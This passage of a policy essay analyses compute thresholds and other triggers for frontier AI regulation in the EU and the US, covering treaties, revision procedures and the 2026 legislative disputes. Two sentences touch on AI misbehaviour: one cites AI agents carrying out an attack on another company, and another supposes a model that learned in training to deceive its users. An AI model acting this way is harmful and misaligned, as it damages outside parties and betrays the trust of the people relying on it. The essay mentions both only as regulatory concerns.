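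Groups have trained models on widely separated machines at a modest scale. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens using machines on three continents. The formula based on model size gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B, trained over the public internet and published in early 2026, has 72 billion parameters and used about 1.1 trillion tokens, for roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That run was among the largest of its kind and used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4. It was also public, and participants advertised for others to join.

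Large companies already train across several sites of their own, as Google did for its first Gemini models. A reader of Ball's essay objected that this is very different from training on scattered laptops. For a regulator it is, because the company that owns or rents all the sites knows the total compute and must report it. Under both the American and the European laws, dividing a run between buildings doesn't change its training compute, so a threshold still applies to decentralised training, but compliance is harder to check. Ball is also not very worried about leading companies evading the rules. He is thinking of other actors, and he grants that nobody knew whether a run could be divided among data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips.

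BIS partly anticipated this tactic. Its 12-million TPP limit applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That description fits a single cloud company with many buildings. It is less clear whether two unrelated companies' data centres become linked when a customer's own software averages results between them. If each site had fewer than 760 chips, the customer would need about 39 sites for a 10^26 run. Regulators could make this harder by adding up each customer's orders across all cloud companies, but they would need a shared register and a way to find out who really controls each customer.

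Decentralised training mainly complicates oversight in the top two rows of the chips table. A developer who needs 290 chips can rent them in one building without attracting attention, and one who needs ten has no reason to split training across sites.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted an international agreement to address low-compute dangers as well as large training runs. The team wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to verify compliance.

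The draft would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American ones, and require approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. The training runs for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b would have exceeded the cap, although the draft would let people keep using existing models. To verify compliance, governments would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, move these clusters into monitored facilities and track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would also check what the chips were doing, and none of the American tools includes such checks.

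The registration line supports the ban at 10^24 FLOP fairly well. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip, a 16-chip cluster would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could break the ban in a reasonable time on a single unregistered cluster. The line does less to enforce the approval rule at 10^22 FLOP, which the same cluster would reach in 18 days. The cluster could run for months without inspectors knowing, so below the registration line the approval rule depends on people obeying it. At the same speed per chip, Byrnes's picture of ten H100s for two weeks comes to about 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, which is under both limits.

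The draft therefore also limits research. It would prohibit work that makes training more efficient, otherwise moves toward superintelligence, or undermines verification, such as better methods for decentralised training. These limits are the part of the draft that addresses a new way of learning, and the caps would not last long without them. At a catch-up rate of 16× a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would fit under the 10^24 cap in 20 months.

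The draft would be very costly. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, or almost 1% of the world's output, and much of it is a bet on models that the draft would forbid. Monitoring would also extend far beyond the companies that build such models. More than half of the chips in use do other work, but inspectors would still have to check recommender systems, drug research and university clusters for hidden training runs. Companies would object to exposing trade secrets, and governments to exposing military ones.

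The limits on research would make it an offence to discover or publish certain mathematics, which in the United States would probably conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. They would also be hard to enforce, since a researcher can work on an algorithm with a notebook and one gaming card. In an essay on AI regulation in general, written a year before the draft, Ball warns that governments that try to control AI this tightly will drive development underground, as prohibition did with drugs.

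The paper concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and the American record of 2026 supports this. Washington and Beijing are still arguing over who may buy chips and are far from pooling them in inspected buildings. American officials cannot fully account for the chips that American companies sell. Someone who expects dangerous systems to keep needing thousands of chips can reasonably reject the draft as disproportionate. The choice is harder for anyone who shares Byrnes's view of the brain, because chip controls that leave research alone would not detect a project of ten H100s, and almost nobody would accept the controls that might detect it.

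## Revising the number in time

The two main compute thresholds in today's laws date from late 2023. President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 FLOP threshold in October, and EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, including its 10^25 FLOP threshold, in December. Since then the leading developers have used far more compute, while others have matched older models with a fraction of the compute. Both changes make the thresholds less accurate, so it matters who can revise them and how long that takes.

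### Who can change it

The European Commission can amend the threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets it do so by delegated act, a legal instrument that it drafts itself. The Center for Data Innovation points out that better algorithms and more efficient hardware are explicit grounds for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because developers can reach the same ability with less compute, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because cheaper computing lets more firms exceed any given threshold.

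The article sets no timetable. The Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary", and it decides when that is. It consults experts from the member states and adopts the amending act, which takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council of the EU objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. A new number therefore normally takes effect three to six months after the Commission adopts it, though the two institutions can shorten the wait by declaring early that they won't object.

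California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department considers technical developments, the scientific literature, standards elsewhere and the views of companies, academics and open-source developers. It cannot change the compute threshold itself, but reports to the legislature, which would have to pass an amendment.

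SB 53 directs the department to keep the definition on models "at the frontier" of AI development. This fits badly with the rest of the law, which is about a fixed amount of harm, because a model that can cause that much harm does not become safer when more advanced models appear. If the department follows its instructions, its recommendations will tend to raise the compute threshold.

In New York and Illinois the number is also part of the statute, so changing it ordinarily takes a new act. The Center for Data Innovation mentions a yearly reassessment only for California. New York amended its law within months of Governor Hochul's signature, but she had signed it on the understanding that it would be amended. A revision that a large company or the governor opposed would probably take much longer.

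### Following the frontier or following a danger

A threshold meant to single out the most advanced models has to rise as the largest training runs grow, while one meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall as better methods reduce the compute needed for that ability. In the table, both thresholds start at 10^26 FLOP. The frontier threshold grows 5× a year, Epoch AI's estimate for leading language models, and the danger threshold falls at the two lower estimates of the yearly efficiency gain, g.

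| Years from now | Threshold that follows the frontier (FLOP) | Threshold that follows a fixed danger, g = 3 (FLOP) | Threshold that follows a fixed danger, g = 6 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After three years the two thresholds are about 3,400 times apart at g = 3 and 27,000 times apart at g = 6. A threshold that stays at 10^26 serves neither purpose, because over time it covers more models that are nowhere near the frontier and misses more models that have the dangerous ability.

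A new learning method that needs little compute would separate the threshold for danger from the threshold for the frontier much faster. In Byrnes's picture, about 6 × 10^21 FLOP could train a dangerous system. If that method appeared two years from now, the danger threshold would have to be more than 400,000 times lower than the frontier threshold. At least at first, the large companies would still be doing enormous runs with older methods, so evidence from the frontier would still support raising the number. A quick revision procedure would not resolve this, because the regulator would first have to decide whether the number should track danger or the frontier.

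Erben and colleagues, in their study for the JRC, advise the Commission to aim the threshold at the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than try to track a fixed level of ability. One reason is that nobody can measure efficiency gains well at the scale of the largest runs, because the experiments would cost too much. Another is that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, so a threshold adjusted to follow them would always be late.

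Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would also cover weak models that firms trained at that scale years ago, and the regulator might need an extra condition, such as a date of development, to exclude them. Society may also adapt to an ability, for example because defenders have acquired better tools, and the law could then safely ignore it. For these reasons, when abilities spread to models that need less compute, Erben and colleagues would have the regulator try other legal tools first and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

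This advice fits the AI Act better than the American state laws, because the Act's standard moves with the frontier and theirs is fixed. Even in Europe it has a drawback. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 would capture too many models, including earlier ones that probably pose no systemic risk. But a European threshold of 10^26 would have covered Grok 3 and missed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored as well as Grok 3.

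### Formula, schedule or standing body

Erben and colleagues compare several ways to keep a frontier threshold up to date. A formula could set it automatically, for instance at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. They warn that a formula would make planning harder for developers, and that companies might disclose runs selectively to influence the threshold.

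A formula based on public estimates would also depend on companies disclosing their training runs. Grok 4 was still the largest known run a year after its release, so the formula would have left the threshold unchanged for that year. A regulator could instead use the confidential figures that developers report to it, but then outsiders could not check how it set the threshold.

Regular reviews are more predictable. Erben and colleagues suggest two a year, each looking at how many models the threshold captures, how much recent models have improved and what is known about efficiency. Since frontier compute roughly doubles every six months, each review would have to set the threshold according to where it expects the frontier to be by the next one. Developers could still time their training runs around the review dates. The researchers lean toward continuous assessment by a permanent expert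 body, which would build up technical knowledge and could respond to a breakthrough between reviews. Its decisions would be harder to anticipate, and developers need to know whether the rules will apply before they start a training run, which takes two to six months. The researchers therefore suggest that the body publish the range in which it expects the threshold to lie.

Only developers above the threshold have to notify the Commission. Any of these bodies would therefore have plenty of evidence for raising the number and almost none for lowering it, unless it tested models below the threshold itself.

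### How many models each number catches

Following the advice to aim for 10 to 20 models requires forecasting how many models will exceed a given threshold, and the forecasts are poor. Erben and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to predict how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their estimates range from 25 to 2,007. A regulator with 20 evaluators could perhaps handle 25 models, but not 2,007.

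Epoch AI forecasts that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. If those are running totals, about 170 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP in three years, or 57 a year, which is nearly three times the upper end of what Erben and colleagues want to capture. By their standard, the threshold they proposed in 2025 would need to be raised again before the end of the decade, probably more than once.

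In the United States, the Center for Data Innovation calls the coverage of harmless models a "compliance tax" and argues that the executive order's compute threshold was never meant to apply to hundreds of systems. It wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. That would give a federal agency the power to revise the rule, which the European Commission has and California's Department of Technology lacks.

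### The European revision

The EU has already had one chance to use its power to revise the threshold. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans for an update at a September 18 meeting. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and other experts supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the classification. The Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules because it could change the threshold by itself.

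The French and German request to raise the threshold was self-interested but reasonable. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, which many European companies can afford, and the outside study the Commission had just received recommended the same change. The argument against this is that a higher threshold would exempt strong models along with weak ones.

In April, nine months after the first report of a plan to update the threshold, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. At the end of August, the Center for Data Innovation still gave the European threshold as 10^25 FLOP.

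The table sets out how far compute moves during delays of different lengths.

| Delay | Growth of frontier compute at 5× a year | Fall in compute for a fixed ability, g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, the review interval that Erben and colleagues suggest | 2.2× | 1.7× | 2.4× | 4× |
| 13 months, July 2025 to August 2026 | 5.7× | 3.3× | 7× | 20× |
| 3 years, December 2023 to December 2026 | 125× | 27× | 216× | 4,096× |

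If frontier compute stayed on trend, raising the threshold to 10^26 in August 2026 would have had the same effect, relative to the leaders, as raising it to about 1.7 × 10^25 in July 2025. The revision that the member states were discussing would therefore have lost most of its effect before anyone adopted it.

So far the delay has mostly produced false alarms, which are less harmful than missing a dangerous model. But over the same thirteen months, the compute needed for dangerous abilities also fell. At the median catch-up rate in MIRI's post, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in July 2025 would have taken 5 × 10^24 by August 2026, half the European threshold. Raising the threshold would have put models with that ability even further below it.

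This change should also have been easy to make quickly, because influential governments wanted it, experts supported it, and the affected firms would have gained. A low-compute method would require regulators to do the opposite and place new duties on small developers, who would object, based on evidence that might come from a single laboratory. Since the popular change went undecided for thirteen months, an unpopular one is unlikely to arrive within the two years or less that Byrnes allows between the first sign of such a system and superintelligence.

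### The American dispute of 2026

In the United States, two proposals in June 2026 set compute thresholds that differed by a factor of ten. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, its main safety duties would apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same criteria that the states use. A week later, Anthropic published a framework that would require independent testing of models above 10^25 FLOP and let the government block dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that month that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, as airplanes do.

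The House authors then split their draft into 11 bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act of July 23, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on it in November and a floor vote in December. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with the developer's size.

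In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The company confirmed this and said the bill represented its June framework, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the bill's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In a post partly reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 is still the frontier and predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put the leading models near 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, and argued that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of the rules more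 easily than small ones.

Sacks is probably right about the frontier. At 5× growth a year, the largest runs would have passed 10^27 FLOP within about five months of Grok 4's release. He also has a point about the word "eventually". If computing prices keep halving every two years, a run of 10^25 FLOP that cost $7 million in 2024 costs about $3.5 million now and will cost less than $2 million by the end of 2028. A run of 10^26 FLOP would not fall to $7 million until about 2031.

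Models near 10^25 FLOP are not necessarily harmless. Even Anthropic's threshold would have missed DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored as high as Grok 4. The October draft would let a court block a model only over an imminent threat of roughly the kind that California's law describes, and a fixed danger of that sort is a reason to set a lower compute threshold. A threshold of 10^25 would also match Europe's, which would simplify compliance for companies that sell in both markets.

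How much the tenfold difference matters depends on whether the law also has a size test. A $500 million revenue test like the one in the House draft would exempt a start-up with less revenue from the main duties, even if it passed 10^25 FLOP. The choice of number would then affect only large companies whose strongest models lie between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Without such a test, Sacks's objection is serious.

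Other critics thought Anthropic's draft too weak. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. One of them, Charlie Bullock, who studies AI law, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but wrote that rulemaking, an agency's power to fill in and update the law, was "very strong" in the FRONTIER Act and "almost nonexistent" in Anthropic's version. He was writing about the bills in general, but the point applies to the threshold, because without rulemaking only Congress could revise it. He also gave the best reason for caution, that a hostile president could abuse such powers against a company he disliked. The power to revise the threshold could be abused in this way, by setting it to cover a particular company.

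Anthropic's federal affairs lead, Anthony Cimino, replied that the harm standard of 50 casualties or $1 billion came from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it. Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, considers the standard much too high because the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face would not have met it. If lawmakers lower the harm standard, they should lower the compute threshold too, because less capable models can cause the smaller harms that the new standard would cover.

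In his November 30 essay, Amodei moved the argument away from compute. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists the essay's five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, auditors with employee-like access, speed limits on AI models' self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), pacing the frontier would let the government block a model's training or use if its abilities pass certain limits without matching progress in safeguards. Press accounts of the essay mention no FLOP figure.

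One of his proposals would still affect how long a threshold lasts, by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. If AI systems speed up the search for better algorithms, g rises and every compute threshold becomes outdated sooner. The waiting period would slow this a little.

The essay has critics on both sides. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International) reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill.

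The power to revise a federal number may matter more than its starting value, because the federal bills would displace state law. Saxena reports that the House package would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level and override state rules on how developers build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. California's yearly recommendations might then have nothing left to change. Amodei's essay instead favors federal law as a minimum that states may exceed. Obernolte calls the progress of his bills through the House "frustratingly slow". If Congress set a number and left it unchanged for those three years, then even at g = 3 an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would by the end take less compute than either of the numbers in dispute.

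## Triggers that do not rest on training compute

A legislature that doubts it can keep a compute threshold current could base the trigger on what a model can do, how large its developer is, how many people use it, or what they use it for. Each of these triggers loses some of compute's advantages, especially advance notice. As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out, while a model's abilities depended mainly on scale, governments could track chips and electricity to see which companies were scaling up, and could roughly predict what the next models would do. Some of the alternatives, however, still work when a dangerous model needs little compute.

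### Capability tests in the EU

With a capability trigger, a regulator chooses a dangerous or very advanced skill, sets a pass mark, and imposes duties on the developer of any model that reaches it. The AI Act has a capability trigger as well as a compute threshold. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model poses systemic risk if suitable tests show high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. Its developer must then notify the Commission (articles reproduced in Hannes Snellman, *CHAPTER V*).

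Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model itself if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in Article 51(1)(a). The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results (including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use), and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once the developer has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission says autonomy or tool use "can be decisive", which would help it designate agents, whose ability comes partly from tools that training compute doesn't measure.

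The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its own monitoring or a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* quotes the Act's explanation that this power is for models the Commission did not know about or whose developers failed to notify it. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, developers with new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after designation. The same article requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

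The Commission has not made designation a priority. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document listed the criteria for designating models among the work the Commission was postponing. On August 29, four weeks after its enforcement powers began, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security and outside evaluation and reportedly went to some of the most advanced developers, while another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The article mentions no designation of a model below 10^25 FLOP, though that does not rule one out.

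DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would have been a good candidate for designation when it came out in September 2025, because it scored level with Grok 4 with less than half the training compute set by the European threshold. A year later, the same scores would make a much weaker case, because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time. If the Commission waits, it can lose its grounds for designating a model that is still as dangerous as before.

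Some drafters of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models think capability is the real standard and compute only a rough guide to it. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they say they assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties, and doubted that the 10^25 threshold would keep matching that group. A capability standard depends on reliable tests, however, and developers still run most of those. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and need not disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices so that the Commission could compare them across developers.

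### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It uses a capability trigger with no compute figure. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure in four steps:

1. Federal agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), develop classified tests of advanced cyber abilities and set a threshold.
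2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building reaches the threshold.
3. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help to choose those partners.

Developers take part voluntarily, and this part of the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit. In principle the procedure suits low-compute models well, because a model can qualify regardless of how much compute its training used, and officials can change the threshold without asking Congress.

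Few people know what the threshold is. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* warns that developers may not learn it until the government has made a determination. The White House finalised its framework by the beginning of August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra.

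The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, doubts that the framework is voluntary in practice. During its first two months, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected users for two weeks.

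De Mooy proposes copying the export rules for encryption. Under those rules, the government published the key length above which a product needed review but kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could likewise publish a compute or capability screen, so that developers knew whether to expect a review, and keep the tests classified. A compute screen would have all the weaknesses of compute thresholds.

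Officials may already be screening by something similar. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* relays a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier models from American developers and exempt lower-cost AI. A lower-cost model with dangerous cyber abilities would then skip the tests that could reveal them. The order's tests also cover only cyber abilities, so they would not help officials evaluate a biology model such as Evo 2.

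### When to test, and which models

The most common objection to capability triggers is that a model must exist before anyone can test it. Developers can partly address this by testing checkpoints, the copies of a model that they save during training, or by forecasting the final model's results from smaller versions. But forecasts depend on scaling laws and would be little help for a model that learned in a new way.

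How much the delay matters depends on the danger. Testing before release is early enough to stop customers from misusing a model, but too late to prevent theft of the weights during training or harm from a model that the company uses internally. The delay hardly matters for a distilled model, because training takes so little time. Later tests are more accurate for a model that gains ability from longer reasoning or better tools, since the ability may not exist when training ends.

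The harder problem is knowing which models to test. Suppose developers release 10,000 models in a year, of which 10 are dangerous, and a full evaluation takes two people one week. The evaluation catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Testing every model would take about 400 person-years, find 9 of the 10 dangerous models and raise about 500 false alarms. Now suppose that 200 of the models, including 6 of the dangerous ones, exceed a compute threshold. Testing only those would take 8 person-years and raise about 10 false alarms, but it would find only about 5 of the 10 dangerous models.

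Transformer argues for keeping compute as a first filter because of that saving, though it concedes that testing every model might catch some dangerous ones the filter would miss. The trade-off gets worse as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls. If only one of the ten dangerous models were above the threshold, the regulator would find at most one, however good its tests were.

A short automated test could replace the compute filter. A regulator could run an hour of questions on every new open-weight model that scores well on public benchmarks, and save the full evaluation for those that score highest on the test. This would catch many efficient and distilled models. It would miss models that developers keep private, and it would need separate questions for biology models, whose output may not be text.

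Governments depend on developers to report private models, and a badly designed trigger discourages reporting. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that if duties begin when a developer finds a dangerous property, developers have a reason not to look. This could leave governments much less informed, because they currently learn most of what they know about such properties from developers. The duty to test therefore needs a separate trigger that developers cannot avoid by staying ignorant. The capabilities found in testing can then determine which further duties apply.

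### Regulating the developer

Ball, the policy writer who criticised compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional, and Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, propose regulating companies rather than models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and a legislature could instead count only spending on compute. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

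Some proponents of regulating AI companies rather than individual models compare AI developers to banks. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug that has left the factory does not usually become riskier because of something its maker does later. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. These proponents think AI is closer to banking because the danger depends on how a company trains, guards, combines and monitors its models, as well as on the individual models.

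This approach handles several cases that a compute threshold misses. A covered company must account for a small reasoning model, or a hundred small models working together, just as it must for its largest model. It must also account for its experiments, which the compute laws mostly leave out. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company whose model, trained above the threshold, discovers a much more efficient architecture, which the company then uses to train a powerful successor below the threshold. Under a compute rule, lawmakers would have to decide whether the successor is covered because the earlier model was, and whether the answer changes if people did half of the discovering. Under a developer rule, they would not have to decide this as long as the same company makes both models.

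Regulating the whole company would also protect its methods. If a dangerous system needed only ten chips, the algorithm would be the most valuable thing to steal, and it might fit in a short document. Rules about a model's weights would not require anyone to guard the algorithm, but a supervisor of the whole company could ask how it keeps such secrets and vets its staff.

Regulators would not need to define a "new model" if each company had to report at regular intervals on any new dangerous abilities in the AI it is training, storing or running. Otherwise, lawmakers must decide how much fine-tuning or added software turns an old model into a new one that needs its own disclosures.

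Companies might try to split their research spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that with so few firms at the frontier, evasion would be obvious. Their reply is convincing for the largest companies. A smaller company could more easily dispute which spending counts, since the same chips are often used to serve customers during the day and for research at night.

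Their trigger is weakest against newcomers. At $2 an hour per chip, the two-week run on ten H100s in Byrnes's scenario costs about $6,700. A thousand trial runs of that size to find the method would cost under $7 million. Adding 30 person-years of work at a generous $1 million each would bring the total to about $37 million, less than 4% of the trigger. The sample clause might not apply however much a developer spends, because it describes training on "extensive, diverse datasets", and a brain-like system might learn mostly from its own experience.

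Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their trigger could miss dangerous models once their abilities spread behind the frontier. They would still want it for the leading companies. For everyone else, they write that "we do not have any very good answer", and suggest investing heavily in defences, such as more secure infrastructure. If dangerous work behind the frontier were concentrated in a few firms, a second rule for developers might cover them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt it would stay concentrated for long.

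Whether the trigger works for a new learning method thus depends on who finds the method. If OpenAI or Google does, a developer rule covers the work from the first experiment, which no compute threshold would do. If a start-up or university group does, the rule applies only after the group has raised large sums and started spending them. The rule would be fairly reliable if a wasteful, expensive version comes first, as Greenblatt expects. If a cheap version comes first, as Byrnes expects, both kinds of trigger would miss it.

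### Revenue tests and small developers

Revenue is the other common measure of a developer's size. California, New York and Illinois reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes the federal FRONTIER Act as essentially a national version of the California and New York rules. Revenue is easy to audit, but a revenue test would miss a laboratory that spends billions of investors' money on research before it sells anything, which a research-spending test would cover.

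In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Ball gives a reason to base triggers on company size rather than training compute. American law regulates banks partly according to their capital, and although this distorts their behavior, firms generally want to grow. Compute is a cost that firms already want to cut, so a compute threshold gives them one more reason to train efficiently. By the same reasoning, a revenue test is better than Ball and Ramakrishnan's research-spending test, because research spending is also a cost.

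The venture-capital firm a16z, which invests in start-ups and would benefit from revenue thresholds, also favours them. Its *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues that compute and training-cost thresholds are unlikely to shield small firms as intended, and that the law should regulate how people use AI instead of how companies develop it.

In June 2026, the researchers Joshua Achiam and Yonadav Shavit disagreed about the future of compute thresholds. Achiam, who has since left OpenAI, expected regulation not to use them. Shavit defended them because they protect small developers. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also describes this advantage.

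Shavit's argument is strong against replacing compute thresholds with tests of every model, which a start-up might not be able to afford, but weak against a revenue or spending threshold, which protects small firms more directly and would continue to do so as chips get cheaper. Given the danger that concerns Byrnes, protecting small firms is itself a problem, because any rule that reliably exempts small developers also exempts one with a dangerous model.

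Another proposal is a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules would bind all frontier developers under a government agency's supervision. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering one. The organisation could probably update its rules faster than Congress could change a law, but someone would still have to define a frontier developer.

### Reach

A trigger can also depend on how many people use a service. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online services report their average monthly users, and the Commission can designate any platform or search engine with at least 45 million in the EU. On August 31, 2026, it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first chatbot with that status. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026) reports that the decision was based on an average of 159.1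 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function over six months.

OpenAI must now assess and reduce risks such as those to minors, elections and public security, pay for a yearly outside audit, and give approved researchers access to data. It has until the end of December to comply and faces fines of up to 6% of its global revenue for failing to, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). The European Commission can withdraw a service's designation if the service stays under 45 million users for a year.

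A count of users is objective and doesn't depend on how the model was trained or how much compute that took. It is a sensible trigger for harms that grow with the audience, such as addictive design or political manipulation. But it comes very late, as ChatGPT had launched almost four years before the designation. It is also a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because someone who wants help with a pathogen needs only one account. Nobody can count the users of an open-weight model that people run on their own machines. Annex XIII's criterion of 10,000 business users would apply much earlier, but a model that its developer never releases has no users.

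### Use

Rules about use impose duties based on what people do with an AI system. The AI Act does this for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and border control. The European Commission cites an estimate, made when it proposed the Act, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The Center for Data Innovation points to similar rules in Colorado, Illinois and California that address harms such as discrimination and the misuse of data. The size of the model hardly matters for such harms, and rules about use apply even to a system trained on one chip.

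The costs fall on the many organisations that use AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite Texas's HB 1709, a bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required companies to write a risk plan and an impact assessment for any AI system that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, credit or similar opportunities. A social media site's software decides who sees a job advertisement, so an employer might have needed both documents just to post one there.

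Rules on how AI is used fail to prevent catastrophic harms because a person planning an attack will not comply with requirements such as filing an impact assessment. Users are also unlikely to notice if a model learned in training to deceive people, and they may be the ones it deceives. Checks on the dangerous step itself can help. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they request. Such checks work no matter which model gave the advice, but only against dangers that involve a step someone can monitor.

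### Combining measures

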